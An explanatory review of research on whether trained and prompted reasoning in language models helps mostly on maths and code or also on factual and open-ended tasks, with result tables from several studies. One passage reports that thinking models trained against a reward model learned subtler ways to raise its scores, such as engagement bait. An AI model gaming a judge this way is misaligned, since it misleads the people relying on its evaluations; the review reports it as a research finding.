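A program can compare two numbers or run code against tests, but it can't easily tell whether an essay is good. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, say mathematics is popular because its answers are easy to check, since the problems are well posed and the answer is often a single number. According to Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, the vast majority of research on training reasoning with reinforcement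 learning has used only mathematics and code.

Cheng and colleagues tried to broaden the material to six domains, but mathematics and code still made up 79% of the final 92,000 examples. They started with 232,000 science questions and kept only 3,600, partly because they had to check the answers with another language model, which was less reliable.

This could produce a symbolic split even if the tasks themselves would not. A model trained on such material is rewarded for setting up equations, trying cases and checking results, but never for recalling facts such as which band played at a club. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) adds a reason why the split might grow. It hypothesises that making a language model think raises its expected reward even before this training, which gives the training something to strengthen. If prompted reasoning helps mostly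 with mathematics, the training has the most to strengthen there.

However, the benefits of training don't divide neatly between symbolic and other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on one domain at a time. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training came from another domain. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and questions about tables improved meaningfully only with training in the same domain. Logic puzzles are as symbolic as arithmetic, so the team attribute the difference to how often each domain appeared in the models' earlier training text.

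### Asking a reasoning model to think step by step

If training has taught models to reason about mathematics but not about facts, prompting them to reason should help more with facts than with mathematics. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia) and MATH, with no documents to consult.

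For three of the models, they also suppressed reasoning by making the model leave its thinking section empty. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain from each model's usual reasoning and the further change when the prompt included the cue.

| Model | Gain, TriviaQA | Gain, Natural Questions | Gain, MATH | Cue, TriviaQA | Cue, Natural Questions | Cue, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +14.9 | +6.1 | +55.0 | +1.1 | +1.3 | −0.5 |
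| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +13.7 | +4.9 | +14.2 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

The cue raised recall in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 points on average, and four of the increases were statistically significant. On MATH, the three open models did slightly worse with the cue. Ma and Hewitt conclude that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning about facts by default, whereas their training has already taught them to reason about mathematics.

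GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this conclusion. Its 1.2-point gain on MATH was also significant, and slightly larger than its gain on either set of factual questions. The cue's effect on recall is also small. On TriviaQA, it helped GPT-OSS-20B only about a thirteenth as much as the model's usual reasoning already had. These models evidently reason usefully about facts without a reminder, though perhaps not as well as they could.

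The gains on MATH in the table are probably too low, because the models may still have worked through problems in their replies. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 65.5% with an empty thinking section, which it could hardly have done without working through problems in its replies.

Other tests of the cue found even less benefit. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke and colleagues tried it on graduate-level science questions. It usually raised the average accuracy of non-reasoning models a little but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took considerably longer to answer. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues added "Let's think step-by-step" to prompts for Qwen3 models with thinking mode already on. Average accuracy went from 96.7% to 96.4% on easy questions and from 43.1% to 43.2%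 on hard ones.

These models were going to reason anyway, so the falling value of the prompt doesn't mean that reasoning itself has become less valuable.

### Training a model on trivia

Ma and Hewitt next used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. They gave a reward of 1 for an answer that exactly matched a reference answer and 0.5 for one that only contained it, and they subtracted 0.1 for a badly formatted reply. The model made eight attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for 1,240 steps.

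For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the original model's chains of thought that had led to correct answers. These are the scores with reasoning, in percent. The model answered all the questions from memory, including those from HotpotQA.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned on its own correct reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
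| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

Reinforcement learning on questions from TriviaQA alone improved scores on all five benchmarks, significantly on all but SimpleQA. It also did better than fine-tuning on every benchmark. The model's original training had therefore left it room to improve at factual questions.

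It is less clear that the model learned to reason better. Its average chain of thought on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt found it hard to say how the chains had improved. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model named Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility before answering "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's entire chain of thought was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." A chain like that contains no related facts, so it can't have helped by supplying them.

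Ma and Hewitt didn't test a copy trained by reinforcement learning to answer directly. Without that control, we can't tell whether the gain from reasoning grew or the model just became better at trivia. They did fine-tune some copies to answer without reasoning, but these got only about 26% of TriviaQA questions right, compared with 45% for the original model with its reasoning suppressed. The fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model, so these copies don't provide a fair comparison.

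Trivia training also raised the model's MATH score from 80.9% to 83.9% when the prompt didn't include the cue, but brought no improvement when it did. The gain without the cue suggests that training can help a model reason about kinds of questions it hasn't practised.

### Training models to think about ordinary requests

Some researchers have trained models to reason about requests that have no single right answer. *Thinking LLMs* (2024), from researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, was an early attempt. The team had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 write private thoughts before each response, then used a second model to judge the responses without seeing the thoughts. They trained the first model to prefer the highest-scoring responses and the thoughts that preceded them. They also trained a copy the same way to respond without thoughts, a control that Ma and Hewitt lacked.

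Before training, asking the model for thoughts lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, from 24.9% to 17.3%. Training reversed this effect. The best trained version with thoughts reached 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for the best one without them, though the lead was smaller, at 2.4 points, after the last round of training.

When the results were split into 20 categories, marketing, health, and language and translation showed large gains. On GSM8K, a separate math test, the model's score fell from 69.7% before training to 51.3% after training without thoughts, and the versions trained with thoughts scored even lower. Only 2.2% of the training requests were mathematical.

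Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, used a similar design with a stronger training method. They trained models on 7,500 real user requests and rewarded them according to a second model's prediction of what people would prefer. Each thinking model again had a counterpart trained the same way without thinking. The table gives the difference between the two, in points on each benchmark's scale. The chat column averages three benchmarks, and PopQA tests recall of less popular facts.

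| Starting model | Chat | Creative writing | Following instructions | PopQA | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.3 | −3.3 | −2.1 | +5.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +3.7 | +4.8 | +2.1 | −1.6 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +8.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +7.4 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.6 | −1.6 |

Thinking improved chat scores in every case and usually improved scores in the next three columns. It lowered three of the four scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. On MATH-500, the thinking models did not substantially outperform those without thinking. This pattern is roughly the opposite of reasoning helping only on symbolic tasks. But the models without thinking could still write out their working in the response, so the comparison may hide a gain on mathematics.

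The chat scores call for some caution because they measure what a judge prefers. Bhaskar and colleagues found that thinking models learned subtler ways to raise their reward-model scores, such as engagement bait, while non-thinking models relied on surface features such as bullet lists. However, human raters also preferred one of the thinking models to its non-thinking counterpart.

### The same tasks after different training

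The clearest evidence that training matters comes from *Scale or Reason?* by Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025). They had one large Qwen3 model answer the same prompts with its thinking mode on and off. They then trained smaller models to imitate either the reasoned answers or the ordinary ones. They trained some on 1.3 million general prompts and others on 300,000 mathematical ones.

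This table gives the difference between students trained with and without reasoning, in percentage points. All the tasks are open-ended. The general ones are reading comprehension, questions in a conversation, and following instructions.

| Size of student | General tasks, general training | General tasks, maths training | Maths tasks, general training | Maths tasks, maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
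| 0.5B | +16.4 | −23.6 | +4.7 | −5.3 |
| 1.5B | +23.5 | −12.5 | +19.6 | +3.2 |
| 3B | +12.5 | −11.2 | +15.5 | +12.0 |
| 7B | +14.0 | −6.1 | +21.3 | +14.0 |
| 14B | +8.1 | −1.6 | +21.1 | +14.9 |

On the general tasks, reasoning helped every student with general training and harmed every student with mathematical training. Testing only the mathematically trained students would have shown a split between symbolic and general tasks in all but the smallest, but that split would have come largely from their training.

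The harm shrinks as the models get larger, and it doesn't occur in every format. On general multiple-choice questions, the two largest student models gained 6.6 and 8.7 points from reasoning even after mathematical training. The two sets of prompts differ in size, so subject matter may not be the only cause.

When training on mathematics makes a model worse at other tasks, imitation may matter more than the mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone in two ways. Before this training, the model averaged 45.7% on four tasks that need little reasoning, including conversation and following instructions. Its average fell to 21.1% when it learned to imitate another model's chains of thought, but rose to 53.2% with reinforcement learning. Some of the fall probably reflects unusable answers, since the imitating model scored only 1.7% on one set of conversational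 questions. These scores compare models before and after training, so they don't measure the gain from reasoning. They suggest that mathematical training can improve performance on other tasks if the model learns from its own attempts.

### Thinking on and off in other subjects

OptimalThinkingBench shows that thinking adds little on easy questions in 72 domains, from mechanics to history. Aggarwal and colleagues had a model without a thinking mode answer each question eight times, and kept only the 1,327 it got right every time. One of them is how many centimetres there are in a metre-long rod. These questions test whether models waste effort on easy ones, so they can't show whether thinking helps with hard questions about history.

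Even here, with 133 easy mathematics problems included, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95.9% to 98.1% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 97.4% to 99.3%, removing more than half of each model's errors. The benchmark's hard half is biased the other way, because the team kept only tasks on which a small thinking model clearly beat a large model without thinking.

Later papers sometimes use the benchmark to support broader claims. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) cites it for the claim that factual questions and simpler benchmarks such as GSM8K often need little or no reasoning. In the paper's own tests, ten open models scored between 11% and 47% on GSM8K when answering directly.

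Several papers from 2026 compare the same model with thinking on and off on tasks that call for judgement. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Thinking changed accuracy by at most 2 points, though it raised the correlation between predicted and real answers in some settings. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude models and a Qwen model judged the credibility of sources. Thinking first did not make any of them better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones.

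*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows why the effect of reasoning should be tested within the same model. The reasoning models it tested scored about 2 points lower than chat models on emotional support, and an earlier version of the analysis attributed the difference to reasoning. The paper withdrew that claim because the difference disappeared in 11 tests that each compared a model with thinking on and off.

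Results are more mixed for forecasting which research ideas will succeed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), thinking raised Qwen3's accuracy by about 5 points, while a chain-of-thought prompt lowered Llama 3.1's from 30.0% to 27.4%. On a second test set, however, Llama's accuracy rose from 12.8% to 36.3% with reasoning, so the drop on the first is weak evidence that trained and prompted reasoning differ. After training on the task, the best 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored 67.5%, compared with 63.4% for one trained to answer directly.

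### Weighing the two readings

Training can't have created the whole split. PaLM had no reinforcement learning on mathematics in 2022, yet its largest gains were already on multi-step arithmetic problems. The limit on what a model can compute in one forward pass also applies however developers train it. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, the two largest students gained more on mathematics than on general tasks even after general training.

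The small or negative gains elsewhere look much more like a product of training. Thinking went from hurting to helping the same Llama model on general requests after training, and the student models' results on general tasks depended on what they had been trained on. In the comparison of 15 benchmarks by Xia and colleagues, only the three models with trained reasoning gained on the law-school questions. The models that Sprague and colleagues tested weren't neutral either. *Thinking LLMs* points out that most models of that time had already been fine-tuned to reason step by step on mathematics.

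The 2026 results on judging sources and predicting survey answers could mean either that reasoning helps little on such tasks or that nobody trained these models to reason about them.

A decisive experiment would train four copies of one base model. Two would practise mathematics and two factual questions, with the same number of examples and the same reinforcement learning method. In each pair, one copy would learn to reason before answering and the other to answer directly. Researchers would then test all four on new questions of both kinds and check the direct answers for hidden reasoning. Training separate copies matters because switching off a reasoning model's thinking doesn't restore the model it came from, as *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes about Claude.

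A comparison of prompted and trained reasoning would also have to use matching prompts, because an instruction can evidently change a model's answers even when no reasoning comes before them. Sin and colleagues found that asking Llama 3.1 8B to answer first and justify the answer afterwards raised its score on MMLU Pro from 27.5% to 37.2%.

If the split comes from the tasks themselves, reasoning should help more with mathematics in both pairs. If the split comes from training, reasoning should help more with whichever kind of question the pair was trained on.
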